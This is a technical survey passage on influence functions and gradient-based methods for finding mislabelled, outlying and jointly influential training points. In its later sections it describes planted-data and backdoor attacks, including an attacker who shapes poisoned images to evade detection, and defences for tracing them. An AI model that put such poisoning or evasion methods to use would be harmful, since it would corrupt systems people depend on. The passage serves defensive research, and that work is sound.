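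Hu and colleagues tested the theory on small image models with 5,000 training points and 500 test points. As predicted, the error began to fall once the number of rows was comparable to the effective dimension. Using ten to a hundred times as many rows as the effective dimension was enough to come close to the best agreement with retraining. More damping made the projection more accurate, but the amount that made it most accurate wasn't the amount that best predicted the results of retraining. They also note that discarding directions with low curvature barely changes the damped score, although other recent work suggests that these directions are important for matching the true leave-one-out effect.

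Heo and colleagues choose the directions instead of drawing them at random. They first keep the directions with the highest estimated curvature. From these, they select the ones along which the curvature-corrected training gradients are largest on average. They store only the sign of each remaining coordinate, plus one average size per layer. This reduces the storage for the 32-billion-parameter model from 62.4 GB to about 116 KB per example. Processing an example takes about a quarter of a second on one GPU, so a million examples take nearly three days.

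On GPT-2, the compressed scores predicted the results of retraining better than rival methods that used 16 times the storage. Retraining the larger models would have taken too much compute, so Heo and colleagues compared the compressed scores' rankings with those from uncompressed gradients.

These tests measure average agreement, which could hide a problem with outliers. A direction that matters for only one example in a million adds little to an average over all examples, so the method may discard it. The outlier would then have a short column even though its true parameter shift is long. Before relying on compressed gradients to find outliers, an analyst could add a few artificial ones to the training data and check that the search finds them.

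### Choosing reference points by class

To find wrong labels, people often use a small reference set with checked labels as the test points. The simplest method averages each training point's scores over this set and flags the points with the most negative averages. The average is the signed sum divided by the number of reference points, so positive and negative scores can cancel here too.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, trace much of the noise in this average to pairs of points from different classes. They consider gradients for the last layer only. As in a linear classifier, the dot product of two gradients is then the dot product of the residual vectors times the similarity of the inputs, here measured in the network's internal representation. Suppose there are C classes, and the model gives each of two points a probability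 α for its own label and divides the rest equally. The dot product of the residual vectors is then

C(1 - α)²/(C - 1) if the labels match,

-C(1 - α)²/(C - 1)² if they differ.

With ten classes, the value for matching labels is nine times as large in magnitude as the value for differing labels. A small change in the predicted probabilities can flip the sign of the smaller value. With two classes, the values are equally large, so the noise has to come from the internal representations.

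A mislabelled point usually does most harm to the class it really belongs to. Nguyen and colleagues therefore average each training point's scores within each class of reference points and keep the lowest average. Suppose a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", and its average scores are -6 on cats, +5 on dogs and +0.5 on trucks. The overall average is about -0.2, which looks harmless, but the lowest class average is -6. For a correctly labelled cat with averages of +1, -0.2 and +0.1, the lowest is only -0.2. This method needs no more scores than a simple average.

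They tested it on film reviews, pairs of sentences, pairs of computer programs, and names of people and places in news text, after randomly changing some labels. The reference set had 50 clean examples per class, and using from 10 to 1,000 made no significant difference. Choosing the lowest class average found more wrong labels and gave more consistent results for ordinary influence functions, TracIn and the plain dot product of gradients. In the news text, the simple average gave many mislabelled words a positive score, as if they helped the model, but their class-based scores were almost always negative.

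It did not help when the score was the cosine between two gradients. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the cosine already removes the noise from reference points with very long gradients. But it also removes the length of the training gradient, which helps identify mislabelled points because their gradients tend to be long. They suggest scaling only the reference gradients to equal length, but leave this for future work.

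Their evidence that points of the same class nearly always help each other comes from dot products without the inverse Hessian, and this may exaggerate the pattern. Koh and Liang compared the two kinds of score on images of the digits 1 and 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, because pixel values are never negative. When they included it, many harmful training images had the same label as the test image. The class-based method still worked with scores that included the inverse Hessian, so its success doesn't depend on this pattern being exact.

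Myrtakis and colleagues obtained less favourable results on images and tables, where the class-based summary was no better than self-influence at finding wrong labels.

### Later work on wrong labels

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, use only the test points that the model misclassifies, which have long gradients and are the errors an analyst wants to explain. To imitate a bias against one group, they relabelled 20% of the 9s in a set of handwritten 4s and 9s as 4s. They trained a small network and averaged each training image's influence over the misclassified test images. With one cutoff, they caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and flagged only 0.40% of the correctly labelled images. That is roughly 1,070 wrong labels and 40 false alarms, so about 96% of the flagged images were mislabelled.

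The method was less successful on chest X-rays, where Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. The mislabelled scans again tended to have more harmful scores, but many correctly labelled scans did too. For one misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training scans had wrong labels, and some of the others contained odd patterns or artefacts. This is weak evidence that the method detects wrong labels, though finding the artefacts may be useful in itself. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the network may not have learned the X-rays well enough, or that computing the Hessian for only the last layer made the scores unreliable.

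Correct labels matter more when the reference set contains only misclassified points. If a test image has the wrong label, the model may "misclassify" it by giving the correct answer. Training images that support this answer then appear harmful, and the analyst may flag good data.

A rival method uses a reference set but no gradients. Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, compare inputs by their representations just before the network's final layer. For each training point, they find the most similar reference points and count how many share its label. A low count suggests that the label is wrong, and they propose the most common label among those points as the correction. They report that this method detects wrong labels better than gradient-based methods, including the class-based one.

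Dang and colleagues offer a possible explanation. When only 5% to 10% of labels are wrong, a large network tends to memorise them, and the gradients of the mislabelled points shrink, which also shrinks their influence scores. The network's internal representations of these points can still resemble those of their true class. Comparing representations may therefore be the better way to find wrong labels, but it does not measure how much a wrong label has changed the model's predictions.

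## Can outliers be found from training gradients alone?

The results of the searches described so far depend on which test points the analyst chooses. Three methods avoid this by using only the training gradients. The first ranks training points by self-influence, the second looks for a direction that many unusual gradients share, and the third passes the gradients to a general-purpose outlier detector.

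### Ranking by self-influence

An analyst can look for wrong labels this way by training the model, computing every point's self-influence, and checking labels from the highest score down. Koh and Liang ranked the emails for their spam filter by self-influence because they assumed that the person cleaning the training data has no test set. Leaving a mislabelled email out of training would raise the loss on that email a lot, because the other emails give its label little support.

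Koh and Liang (2017) simulated an inspector who checks 4,147 emails in order of self-influence and corrects each flipped label, and they repeated this 40 times with different flips. In logistic regression, self-influence is the squared probability that the model gives to the opposite of the recorded label, times x^T H^-1 x / n. The second factor is larger for emails with unusual words, so among emails that the model fits equally badly, the inspector reaches those first. A ranking by loss would not separate them.

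Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, offer a theoretical reason for this practice. They work with TRAK, an attribution method that scores training point i on a test point by

φ_test^T Q^-1 φ_i.

Here φ is a gradient, and Q is the average of φφ^T over the training set plus a little damping. Self-influence is then SI(i) = φ_i^T Q^-1 φ_i. If φ is the gradient of a linear model's prediction, which is the input itself, SI(i) without damping is n times the leverage, so Li and colleagues equate the two. But leverage doesn't depend on labels, so it could not detect a randomly flipped one. Their implementation uses the gradient of the loss, which depends on the label, so it measures leverage among the gradients rather than among the inputs.

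Their theorem concerns how far a TRAK score can move when the training data change slightly. If a little weight moves onto a point z, Q changes, and the score changes at a rate that depends on z through the product

(φ_test^T Q^-1 φ_z) × (φ_i^T Q^-1 φ_z).

To bound how fast this product varies with z, they need a distance between data points. The ordinary distance between gradients gives a useless bound, because Q^-1 greatly magnifies small differences along directions in which the gradients vary little. In their network, the largest eigenvalue of Q was about 270,000 times the smallest. They therefore use the "natural" distance

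√((φ_z - φ_z')^T Q^-1 (φ_z - φ_z')),

which magnifies those differences in the same way. It equals the ordinary distance after the change of coordinates ψ = Q^-1/2 φ. In the new coordinates the product is (ψ_test · ψ_z)(ψ_i · ψ_z), and the squared length of ψ_i is SI(i). By the product rule, the slope with respect to ψ_z is ψ_test(ψ_i · ψ_z) + ψ_i(ψ_test · ψ_z). Its length is at most

2 √SI(test) × √SI(i) × R,

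where R is the length of the longest ψ in the training set. If the data move by an average natural distance of ε, the score moves by at most about ε times this bound. With the natural distance, Li and colleagues could guarantee the order of 68.7% of the pairs of scores they compared, and with the ordinary distance none.

They describe self-influence as equal to the constant that governs stability, but the proof gives only an upper bound. A point with high self-influence may have unstable scores, or the bound may be loose for it. R depends on the most extreme training point, so one outlier loosens the bound for all the others. The calculation also holds the gradients fixed, although retraining would change them. The proof doesn't address wrong labels. Li and colleagues argue that mislabelled points lie in sparsely populated regions, where self-influence is large, but how often that is true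 can only be determined by experiment.

They flipped 5,000 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 and trained only the final layer of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. A randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher self-influence than a randomly chosen correct one with probability 0.970 (the AUROC). The top 20% of the ranking contained 94.1% of the wrong labels. That is about 4,700 of 10,000 images, so nearly half the images an inspector checked would be mislabelled, but deleting them all would remove more good images than bad ones. The setting also favours the method, because a single layer with 5,130 parameters has little capacity to memorise 5,000 arbitrary labels, so the mislabelled images keep their large gradients.

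### Sever and coordinated outliers

Bad points may also come in groups, for example when an attacker plants fake emails in a spam filter's training data. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, propose the following procedure:

1. Fit the model as usual.
2. Compute every training point's gradient and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction v along which the centred gradients vary most, which is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has them as rows.
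4. Score each point by the squared length of its projection onto v.
5. Remove the points with the highest scores, refit the model, and repeat.

A small group can shift the parameters far only if its gradients are long and point in roughly the same direction, which makes the variance in that direction unusually large. Suppose the group is a fraction ε of the points, and its average gradient differs from that of the good points by a vector of length D. All the gradients average to zero at the fitted parameters, so the average over the good points has length εD. This length measures the damage, since it would be zero if the model had been fitted to the good points alone. The group also adds ε(1 - ε)D² to the variance along the vector. If ε is 0.01 and D is 100 times the standard deviation of the good gradients, the damage is one standard deviation, but the added variance is 99 times the variance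 of the good gradients.

Conversely, if no direction has a variance much above σ², the damage is at most about σ√ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form for Sever. If the good gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, then with probability at least 9/10, Sever ends at parameters where the true average gradient is of order σ√ε, plus any error from incomplete training. The bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters.

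Looking for long gradients can miss such a group when there are many parameters. Suppose ordinary gradients have 500 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their lengths are then about 22.4, give or take 0.7. If a tenth of the points have gradients shifted by 5 in one direction, the typical length of those gradients after centring is 22.8, which is within the ordinary range. But along that direction the shifted gradients average 4.5 and the others -0.5, so most of the shifted ones are easy to pick out.

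A lone outlier has to compete with the combined spread of all the other points. Among 10,000 points, its gradient must be about 100 times the standard deviation of the others before it supplies half the variance in its direction. In the dataset with four points on the line y = x and an outlier at (10,0), there are few points to compete with:

| Point | Self-influence with the Hessian | Self-influence with Q | Gradient length | Sever score |
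|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.78 | 3.22 | 1.46 | 0.10 |
| (1,1) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| (2,2) | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1.57 | 2.30 |
| (3,3) | 0.64 | 2.70 | 5.64 | 31.4 |
| (10,0) | 0.38 | 3.54 | 6.40 | 40.5 |

Ordinary self-influence lacks the leverage factor, so it ranks the outlier third. The other three scores rank the outlier first, though none by a wide margin. Once Sever removes it, the line fits the other points perfectly, all the gradients are zero, and the procedure stops.

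The version of Sever with the guarantee removes every point whose score reaches a random threshold between zero and the highest score. Here it would always remove the outlier, but would also remove (3,3) 78% of the time. A point's chance of removal is proportional to its score, so if the outliers account for more than half of the total score, the filter removes more outliers than good points on average. In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler rule that removes a fixed share of the points in each round.

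Sever was tested on 4,137 emails from the Enron collection, with a support vector machine as the spam filter and an attack designed to evade outlier detectors. The test error without any attack was 3%. When the attacker added 1% of bad emails, the error under the most damaging attack was 7.3% with Sever and between 13.4% and 20.5% with the alternatives, which included removing points with unusual inputs, high losses or large gradients.

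When 3% of the emails were planted, Sever's error reached 13.5%. The filter classified some of the planted emails correctly, so their gradients were zero until Sever had removed others. A third round of removal reduced the error to at most 7.4% for the six attacks that had caused this problem.

On a drug discovery regression task where 10% of the points were bad, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on clean data. Most alternatives did worse than removing nothing because they mainly deleted good points, which gave the remaining bad points more influence.

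These experiments set the number of points to remove from the true share of bad points, which an analyst wouldn't know. The theory also requires that the gradients of good points have no dominant direction, and Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that real data often have a few such directions. In a classifier, the top direction may just separate two ordinary classes. Centring the gradients and removing points separately within each class reduces this problem and improved their results.

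### Outlier gradient analysis

The simplest proposal is to run an existing outlier detector on the gradients. In *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (2025), Chhabra, Li and colleagues compute each training point's gradient, usually for the last layer only, flag a chosen number of outliers, delete them and retrain. They try two kinds of detector, neither of which needs the Hessian. One flags the longest gradients, using either the sum of absolute coordinates (L1) or Euclidean length (L2). The other is an isolation forest, which splits the data repeatedly at random values of random coordinates and flags the points that end up alone after few splits.

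Their argument starts from the formula for a training point's total influence on a validation set. The only term that varies between training points is the point's own gradient, so they look for harmful points among the gradients. They also assume that most training points help a converged model and only a small minority harm it, which would make the harmful points outliers.

The formula does not imply this premise. In the earlier example, the training values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 have a fitted mean of 10. If the validation data average 12, removing any of the four small values brings the mean closer to 12, whereas removing 40 lowers it to 2.5. Four of the five training points are therefore harmful, and the outlier is helpful. The premise is more plausible when most labels are right and the validation data resemble the correctly labelled part of the training data. Even then, you can't tell from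 a gradient's length whether a point helps or harms, since the gradients g and -g are equally long but have opposite influence on every test point.

Chhabra and colleagues tested the method on two interlocking half-moons of points, with 20 wrong labels among the 250 training points. The network trained on all 250 points classified 90% of the test points correctly.

| Method | Accuracy at flagging wrong labels | Test accuracy after trimming |
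|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 length | 98% | 87% |
| Isolation forest | 96% | 96% |
| Influence with the exact Hessian | 90% | 90% |
| Three approximate influence scores | 82% | 91% |

Flagging nothing would have scored 92% in the middle column, which is better than the influence scores did. The length rules made only five mistakes in 250, yet trimming with them lowered the test accuracy, so finding the wrong labels doesn't necessarily improve the model. There were only 100 test points, though, so the drop amounts to only three of them and the isolation forest's gain to six.

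The larger experiments used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, whose labels include real mistakes by human annotators. Chhabra and colleagues removed 5% of the images and retrained a ResNet-34. The table shows test accuracy averaged over five runs, and the last column shows the best of eight rival methods.

| Labels | Wrong | Untrimmed | L1 length | L2 length | Isolation forest | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
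| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9% | 90.87 | 91.86 | 92.21 | 91.36 | 92.07 |
| CIFAR-10N, one annotator | 17% | 89.17 | 90.66 | 90.25 | 90.20 | 90.09 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst label | 40% | 82.27 | 84.20 | 82.99 | 83.72 | 83.65 |
| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 57.36 | 60.32 | 61.40 | 60.99 | 60.94 |

Trimming helped in every case, but the length rules have only a small advantage over the best rival. One of them leads each row, but not always the same one, so an analyst would have to choose between them in advance. The ranking of methods also changes with the amount trimmed. On the worst labels, an ordinary influence score reached 84.51% when Chhabra and colleagues trimmed 2.5% of the images, slightly above the best result their own methods reached at any amount. Where 40% of the labels are wrong, trimming 5% of the images leaves at least seven eighths of the wrong labels in place, so the gains there come from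 removing a few especially damaging images rather than from cleaning the data.

The comparison also puts the rival influence scores at a disadvantage. To keep the test set hidden, Chhabra and colleagues computed total influence on the training set. But the training gradients sum to zero at a minimum, so every such score would be exactly zero for a fully trained model. In practice, the scores differ from zero because of incomplete training and regularisation. These results therefore can't show that gradients alone do better than influence scores computed on a separate validation set.

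Self-influence doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't add up gradients from different points. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on four text tasks with 20% of the labels flipped, keeping the best-scoring 70% of the examples. The isolation forest gave the best results on three tasks and tied with self-influence, its closest competitor, on the fourth. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs with 40% of the labels flipped, trimming by L1 length raised accuracy from 49.2% to 51.5%. A fast influence approximation reached the same accuracy but took four times as long.

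### Hard, rare or wrong?

A large gradient at the end of training means the model still fits a point badly. The label may be wrong, but the point may also be ambiguous, like the photograph of a dog with a fish, or be of a rare kind. When Li and colleagues removed the most influential images from a smaller CIFAR-10 training set, test accuracy didn't consistently fall. They suggest that these images were a mixture of outliers, hard examples and mislabelled ones.

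Vo, Nguyen and Gupta (2026), in *TAKE*, call the tendency of noisy and difficult examples to dominate such scores the hard-sample bias. If a gradient has length ℓ, its self-influence (without the factor 1/n) lies between ℓ²/μ_max and ℓ²/μ_min, where μ_max and μ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian. Suppose that clean points end training with gradients no longer than a, and noisy points with gradients no shorter than b. The noisy points then score higher on average by at least

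b²/μ_max - a²/μ_min.

This is positive if b is large enough compared with a, as someone looking for wrong labels would want. But the proof uses only the lengths of the gradients, so it also holds if the "noisy" points are hard examples with correct labels.

Vo and colleagues' remedy relies on the fact that networks usually fit regular patterns first and memorise wrong labels late. Their score adds up the reciprocals of a point's gradient length at 20 stages of training, with more weight on the early stages, so points that the model fits early score highly. To show that this reduces the bias, they assume that noisy points have shorter gradients than clean points at the end of training, because the network has memorised them. Their proof that the bias exists assumes the opposite. Each assumption may hold for some networks, but both can't hold for the same network at the same stage of training.

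Their evidence comes from compressing text datasets. They reduced 120,000 news articles to a synthetic set a thousandth of that size and trained the language model BERT on it. Test accuracy was 80.9% without gradient-based weights, 78.3% with weights from the last stage of training, and 86.5% with weights that favoured the early stages. Early gradients were clearly more useful for compression, but the experiment did not measure how well they separate hard examples from mislabelled ones.

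Direction may help where length does not. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, measure how many directions the centred last-layer gradients spread over. If p_k is the share of the total variance along the k-th eigenvector, the effective rank is

exp(-(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + …)).

The effective rank equals the number of directions if they all have equal shares of the variance, and 1 if a single direction has all of it. Each point's score is how much the effective rank falls when its gradient is deleted. Extra variance in a direction raises the effective rank only if that direction's share is below 1 divided by the effective rank. With shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, for example, the effective rank is 1.9 and the limit is 0.53, so a long gradient along the first direction lowers the effective rank, and one along either of the others raises it. A hard example whose gradient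 follows a common direction would therefore not score highly just because the gradient is long.

In their networks, the effective rank rose while the network was memorising wrong labels and fell afterwards. At the peak, between 69% and 96% of the 100 highest-scoring images had wrong labels in experiments with randomly flipped labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10N, where the wrong labels are human mistakes, 94% did. This is good evidence that the highest-scoring images are mostly mislabelled, but not much evidence about images further down the list. An analyst also has to save the gradients throughout training, because the peak is recognisable only after it has passed, when the signal is weaker. A rare example with a correct label may also have a gradient in an unusual direction, so this score is better suited to separating mislabelled examples from hard ones than from rare ones.

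Another response is to keep the suspicious points and reduce their weight. Wang, Xie and Nakayama (2026), in *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions*, studied a model that rates generated videos on five qualities, such as visual quality and the amount of movement. Self-influence for one quality had almost no correlation with self-influence for another, so a video may have a reliable label for its appearance and an unreliable one for its movement. They therefore computed a separate score for each quality and gave label k of video i a weight proportional to

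1/(1 + exp(z_ik/τ)),

where z_ik is the standardised self-influence and τ sets how sharply the weight falls. The average rank correlation with the reference ratings rose from 0.683 to 0.694. Deleting the videos with the most extreme scores gave 0.696, so the gentler treatment had no overall advantage, though it did better on two of the five qualities. Deleting videos by a single combined influence score lowered the correlation to 0.678.

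Pal, Wang and Chellappa (2026) argue in *DiffInf* that deletion throws away valid pictures along with their bad labels. They train a classifier to sort photographs of faces into three age groups, then use an image generator to alter the photographs with the highest self-influence. If a photograph of an older person is labeled "young", they keep the label and make the face look younger.

| Wrong labels | Accuracy after deleting | Accuracy after altering |
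|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 82.0% |
| 30% | 81.2% | 83.4% |
| 40% | 77.1% | 75.4% |

Altering the photographs was better with up to 30% wrong labels and worse with 40%. At 30%, doing nothing gave 70.4%, so most of the benefit came from no longer training on the original photographs with their labels. The remaining two points may come from keeping the faces or just from having a larger training set.

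Pal and colleagues also report that when 30% of labels were wrong, the top 20% of examples by self-influence included nearly all the wrong labels and few correct ones. This is impossible, because 20% of the data can hold at most two thirds of the wrong labels. They base their conclusion that high self-influence mainly indicates wrong labels rather than difficult examples on this result, so that conclusion needs rechecking.

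### What test gradients add

Test gradients can show whether a training point helps or harms. In the digit experiment by Jørgensen and colleagues, most of the flipped labels had harmful scores and most of the correct ones had helpful scores. Gradient lengths and Sever scores are never negative, and neither is self-influence when the curvature matrix is positive definite, so the signs of these scores can't separate helpful points from harmful ones. A rare but correctly labelled patient whose record is the only guide to similar patients can look the same in these rankings as a mislabelled patient.

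Test gradients also show whether a parameter shift matters for the predictions of interest, which training data can't be used to tell when the model will be used on a different population. Chhabra and colleagues tested this case on American income data, with training and test records from different years or states. They gave the test gradients to another outlier detector as examples of normal points, and it outperformed the rival methods. This version needs test points again, but not a Hessian.

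Searching for outliers without test points has the advantage that the analyst needs no clean reference set and can't miss an outlier through the choice of test points. It doesn't always save computation, because exact self-influence takes one linear solve per training point, but gradient lengths and Sever scores need no solves. An analyst with a small validation set could shortlist points by gradient length or Sever score, then compute influence scores for those points to see which do harm. The shortlist would miss any harmful point with a short gradient.

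## Which influential points do these methods miss?

When a model fits a training point well, the point's gradient is small, so a search for large gradients or large scores misses it. But the model may fit the point well only because the training set contains similar points, and together these points may determine some of the model's predictions.

### The low-loss penalty

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, trace the problem to the chain rule, which makes a training point's gradient the product of two factors. The first is how fast the loss changes with the model's output, and the second is how fast the output changes with the parameters. The first factor shrinks as the fit improves. In logistic regression, for example, if two inputs have the same norm, the gradient for one fitted with 99.9% confidence is a hundredth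 the size of the gradient for one fitted with 90% confidence. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. They prove that in a model with a single output, under squared or logistic loss, whichever of two points has the lower loss always has the smaller first factor.

Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the effect with networks trained to distinguish frogs from aeroplanes. The training set held 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 and 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST, which they had labelled "aeroplane". Networks trained without the zeros did little better than chance on handwritten digits. Networks trained with them classified every test zero as an aeroplane, so the 150 planted images decided those predictions. Yet none of the four existing estimators they tried consistently ranked planted zeros among the five most influential training images for a test zero. Influence functions ranked frogs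 highest. The networks had learned the zeros so thoroughly that the zeros' losses were often several orders of magnitude lower than those of many photographs.

The influence function may still be accurate for each individual zero. If we removed one and retrained, the network would still learn from the other 149 that zeros are aeroplanes, so the true leave-one-out effect is probably tiny. But 150 tiny individual effects don't imply that the group has little effect.

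Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide every gradient by its length. Their best version, GAS, applies this to TracIn:

GAS(i, test) = Σ_t (η_t / b) cos(g_i^(t), g_test^(t))

Here t runs over saved checkpoints, η_t is the learning rate at that stage and b is the batch size. The test gradient uses the model's predicted label, because someone looking for an attack may not know the correct one. Dividing by length improved all four estimators on the planted zeros. On a measure of how well the planted images outrank the clean ones, the improvement was up to a factor of 25. The top five images were then consistently zeros.

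The advantage also appeared without planted data. Hammoudeh and Lowd took test images from ordinary pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, removed the training images ranked highest by each score, and retrained the networks. Whatever share of the data they removed, the networks misclassified the test image at least as often when the renormalised scores were used as when the original scores were used.

### Finding an attack's target

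An attacker who wants a model to misread one particular test point has to give that point some strongly influential training points. The point's row of the influence matrix will then contain an unusual number of high scores, whereas most test points have many weak influences and few strong ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore search along the rows, instead of down the columns:

1. Compute the GAS score of every training point on each test point.
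2. Within each row, subtract the median and divide by a measure of spread that outliers barely affect.
3. Rank the test points by the κ-th largest value in their row, where κ is a small number such as 10.
4. For the top-ranked test point, remove the training points with the most extreme values, retrain, and repeat until the model's prediction for it changes.

Tests of the removal step covered four published attacks. Two were backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when an input contains a hidden trigger, and the other two each targeted a single test point.

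| Attack | Success rate before | Planted points removed | Clean points removed | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, backdoor | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Images, backdoor | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | -0.1 |
| Film reviews, single target | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Images, single target | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

These runs started from a known target. The procedure stops only when the prediction for that target has changed, so the attack on that target always fails. The effect on other inputs with the same trigger is better evidence of whether the procedure works. Cleaning the data for one target reduced the attack's success across all targets from 100% to 4.7% for speech, and from 90.5% to 11.9% for images.

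Finding the target also worked well, with nearly perfect rankings for three of the attacks. For the single-target attack on images, the average of 1 divided by the target's rank was above 0.8, so the target usually came first.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and shapes the planted images to keep their GAS scores low. This lowered the average for finding the target from 0.86 to 0.78, and a similar measure for finding the planted images from 0.73 to 0.68. The drops are small, but this attacker could only approximate GAS, and one with more computing power might do better. Hammoudeh and Lowd expect the method to work poorly if there are fewer planted points than κ, if planted points make up about a tenth of the data and so are no longer unusual, or if they are no more influential than clean ones.

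### Two copies of one outlier

Well-fitted points are not the only ones that can hide each other. Suppose we add a second copy of the outlier (10,0) to the five-point dataset. The fitted slope is now -0.118. Here is what happens when we delete points and refit:

| Removed | Change in slope | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | -0.100 | 0.58 |
| (1,1) | -0.018 | 0.02 |
| (2,2) | +0.021 | 0.06 |
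| (3,3) | +0.030 | 0.29 |
| One copy of (10,0) | +0.036 | 0.06 |
| Both copies of (10,0) | +1.118 | |

When the outlier was alone, its Cook's distance was 22.05. With a second copy in the data, it is 0.06, about the same as for (2,2), because removing one copy leaves the other to keep the fitted line in place. An analyst who checks one point at a time would look at (0,0) first. Correcting the influence function for leverage would not help, because all the changes in the table are already exact.

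Statisticians call this masking. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, cite descriptions of it from 1980 and 1986. For identical points, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give its exact size in least squares. If a dataset contains c copies of a point, each with leverage h, then removing all of them changes a prediction by

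c(1 - h) / (1 - ch)

times as much as removing one. This follows from Koh and colleagues' result that the influence function misses a factor of 1/(1 - ch) for c copies. In the example h is 0.484, so the ratio is 31.4. It has no upper limit, because the denominator approaches zero as the copies' combined leverage approaches 1.

Hu and colleagues expect similar points to behave much like identical ones. They also describe the opposite case, which they call cancellation, where removing two influential points together changes a prediction less than removing just one.

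### Searching for the most influential set

Scoring sets of points instead of single points addresses masking directly. In *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022) define the most influential subset as the set of points, no larger than a given share of the data, whose removal raises a chosen quantity most. Trying every set is rarely possible. In *Finding Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) calculate that checking all sets of 10 among 100 points would take about 200 days if each set took a millionth of a second.

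Dropping such a set can change a study's conclusion. Huang and colleagues describe a trial of small loans to more than 16,500 households, in which dropping 15 households reverses the sign of the result and makes it statistically significant.

A common shortcut, which Fisher and colleagues analyse, estimates the effect of removing a set of points by adding up their individual influence scores. It therefore selects the points with the highest scores, but masking makes those scores unreliable. In the six-point example, the two highest scores for raising the slope belong to (3,3) and one copy of the outlier. Removing that pair raises the slope by only 0.043, while removing both copies of the outlier raises it by 1.118.

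Another approach is to remove the most influential point, refit the model, and repeat. Once one copy of the outlier is gone, the other stands out. Huang and colleagues tested methods for finding less than 1% of the data whose removal could reverse the sign of a least-squares coefficient, and this was the only method that never failed in their tests. Hu and colleagues found that refitting after each removal also helped in classification and neural networks.

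But the first removal can make the search miss the most influential set. If we always remove the point that moves the slope most in either direction, we remove (0,0) and then (1,1). The slope ends at -0.32 with both outliers still in place. If we look only for points that raise the slope, we do find both outliers, though removing the first raises the slope only slightly more than removing (3,3) would (0.036 against 0.030). Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five points in which the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set of three. A search that removes that point first can't find the set, because it never puts a point back.

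Their own algorithm avoids this for a single regression coefficient. Let x_i be a point's input and r_i its residual, after subtracting the part that other variables explain. Removing a set S changes the coefficient by W/G in absolute value, where W is the sum of x_i r_i over the set and G is the sum of x_i² over the points that remain. A set can therefore matter because it has a large W or because it leaves little curvature behind. To find the best set of k points, the algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest ratio, chooses the k points with the highest values of

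x_i r_i + η x_i²,

computes W/G for them, and uses the result as the next guess. It stops when the chosen set no longer changes.

To run the algorithm on the six points, we subtract the average input and label and choose signs so that positive values raise the slope. With η = 0, the highest values are 2.46 for (3,3) and 1.86 for a copy of the outlier, so the first pass selects the same wrong pair as before. The pair's ratio is 0.064, so the second pass adds 0.064 times each squared input. This raises the copies to 3.92 but (3,3) only to 2.57. The algorithm now selects both copies, and the third pass selects them again.

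Konrad and Kuschnig prove that this algorithm always finds the best set, as long as the subtracted parts stay fixed. Here, removing both copies appears to raise the slope by 0.10 when the original averages are held fixed, but raises it by 1.118 when the whole model is refitted. The algorithm picks the right pair but badly understates its effect, so an analyst should refit the whole model without the chosen points.

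In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) measure the variation that a sum of scores hides when the group is already known. Their measure is half the variance of the members' scores on a test point. In their experiments, estimates tended to be less accurate for groups with more variation. However, they drew their groups at random, and masked outliers are an exception. Two identical copies of an outlier have identical scores, so the variance is zero, yet the summed estimate is too small by a factor of 30.

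Their correction handles this case. It divides a group into clusters of similar members and reweights each cluster's contribution to account for the group's own curvature. For c identical points in least squares without damping, a single cluster with weight 1/(1 - ch), which is 30.4 in the example, gives the exact answer. But the correction helps only if the analyst already suspects the two points.

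### Memorised examples and their near twins

A training point can also matter a great deal to one test point and hardly at all to the rest. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this by retraining instead of with gradients. They define the influence of a training example on a test example as

P(correct on the test example, if trained with the training example) - P(correct on it, if trained without),

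where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. They define memorisation as the influence of a training example on itself. A value near 1 means that a network gets the label right only if it has seen it. To estimate these values for all pairs at once, Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For each training image, they then compared the networks that had seen it with those that had not.

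Each selected pair consisted of a training image and a test image from the same class, where the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in them | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 1,298 |

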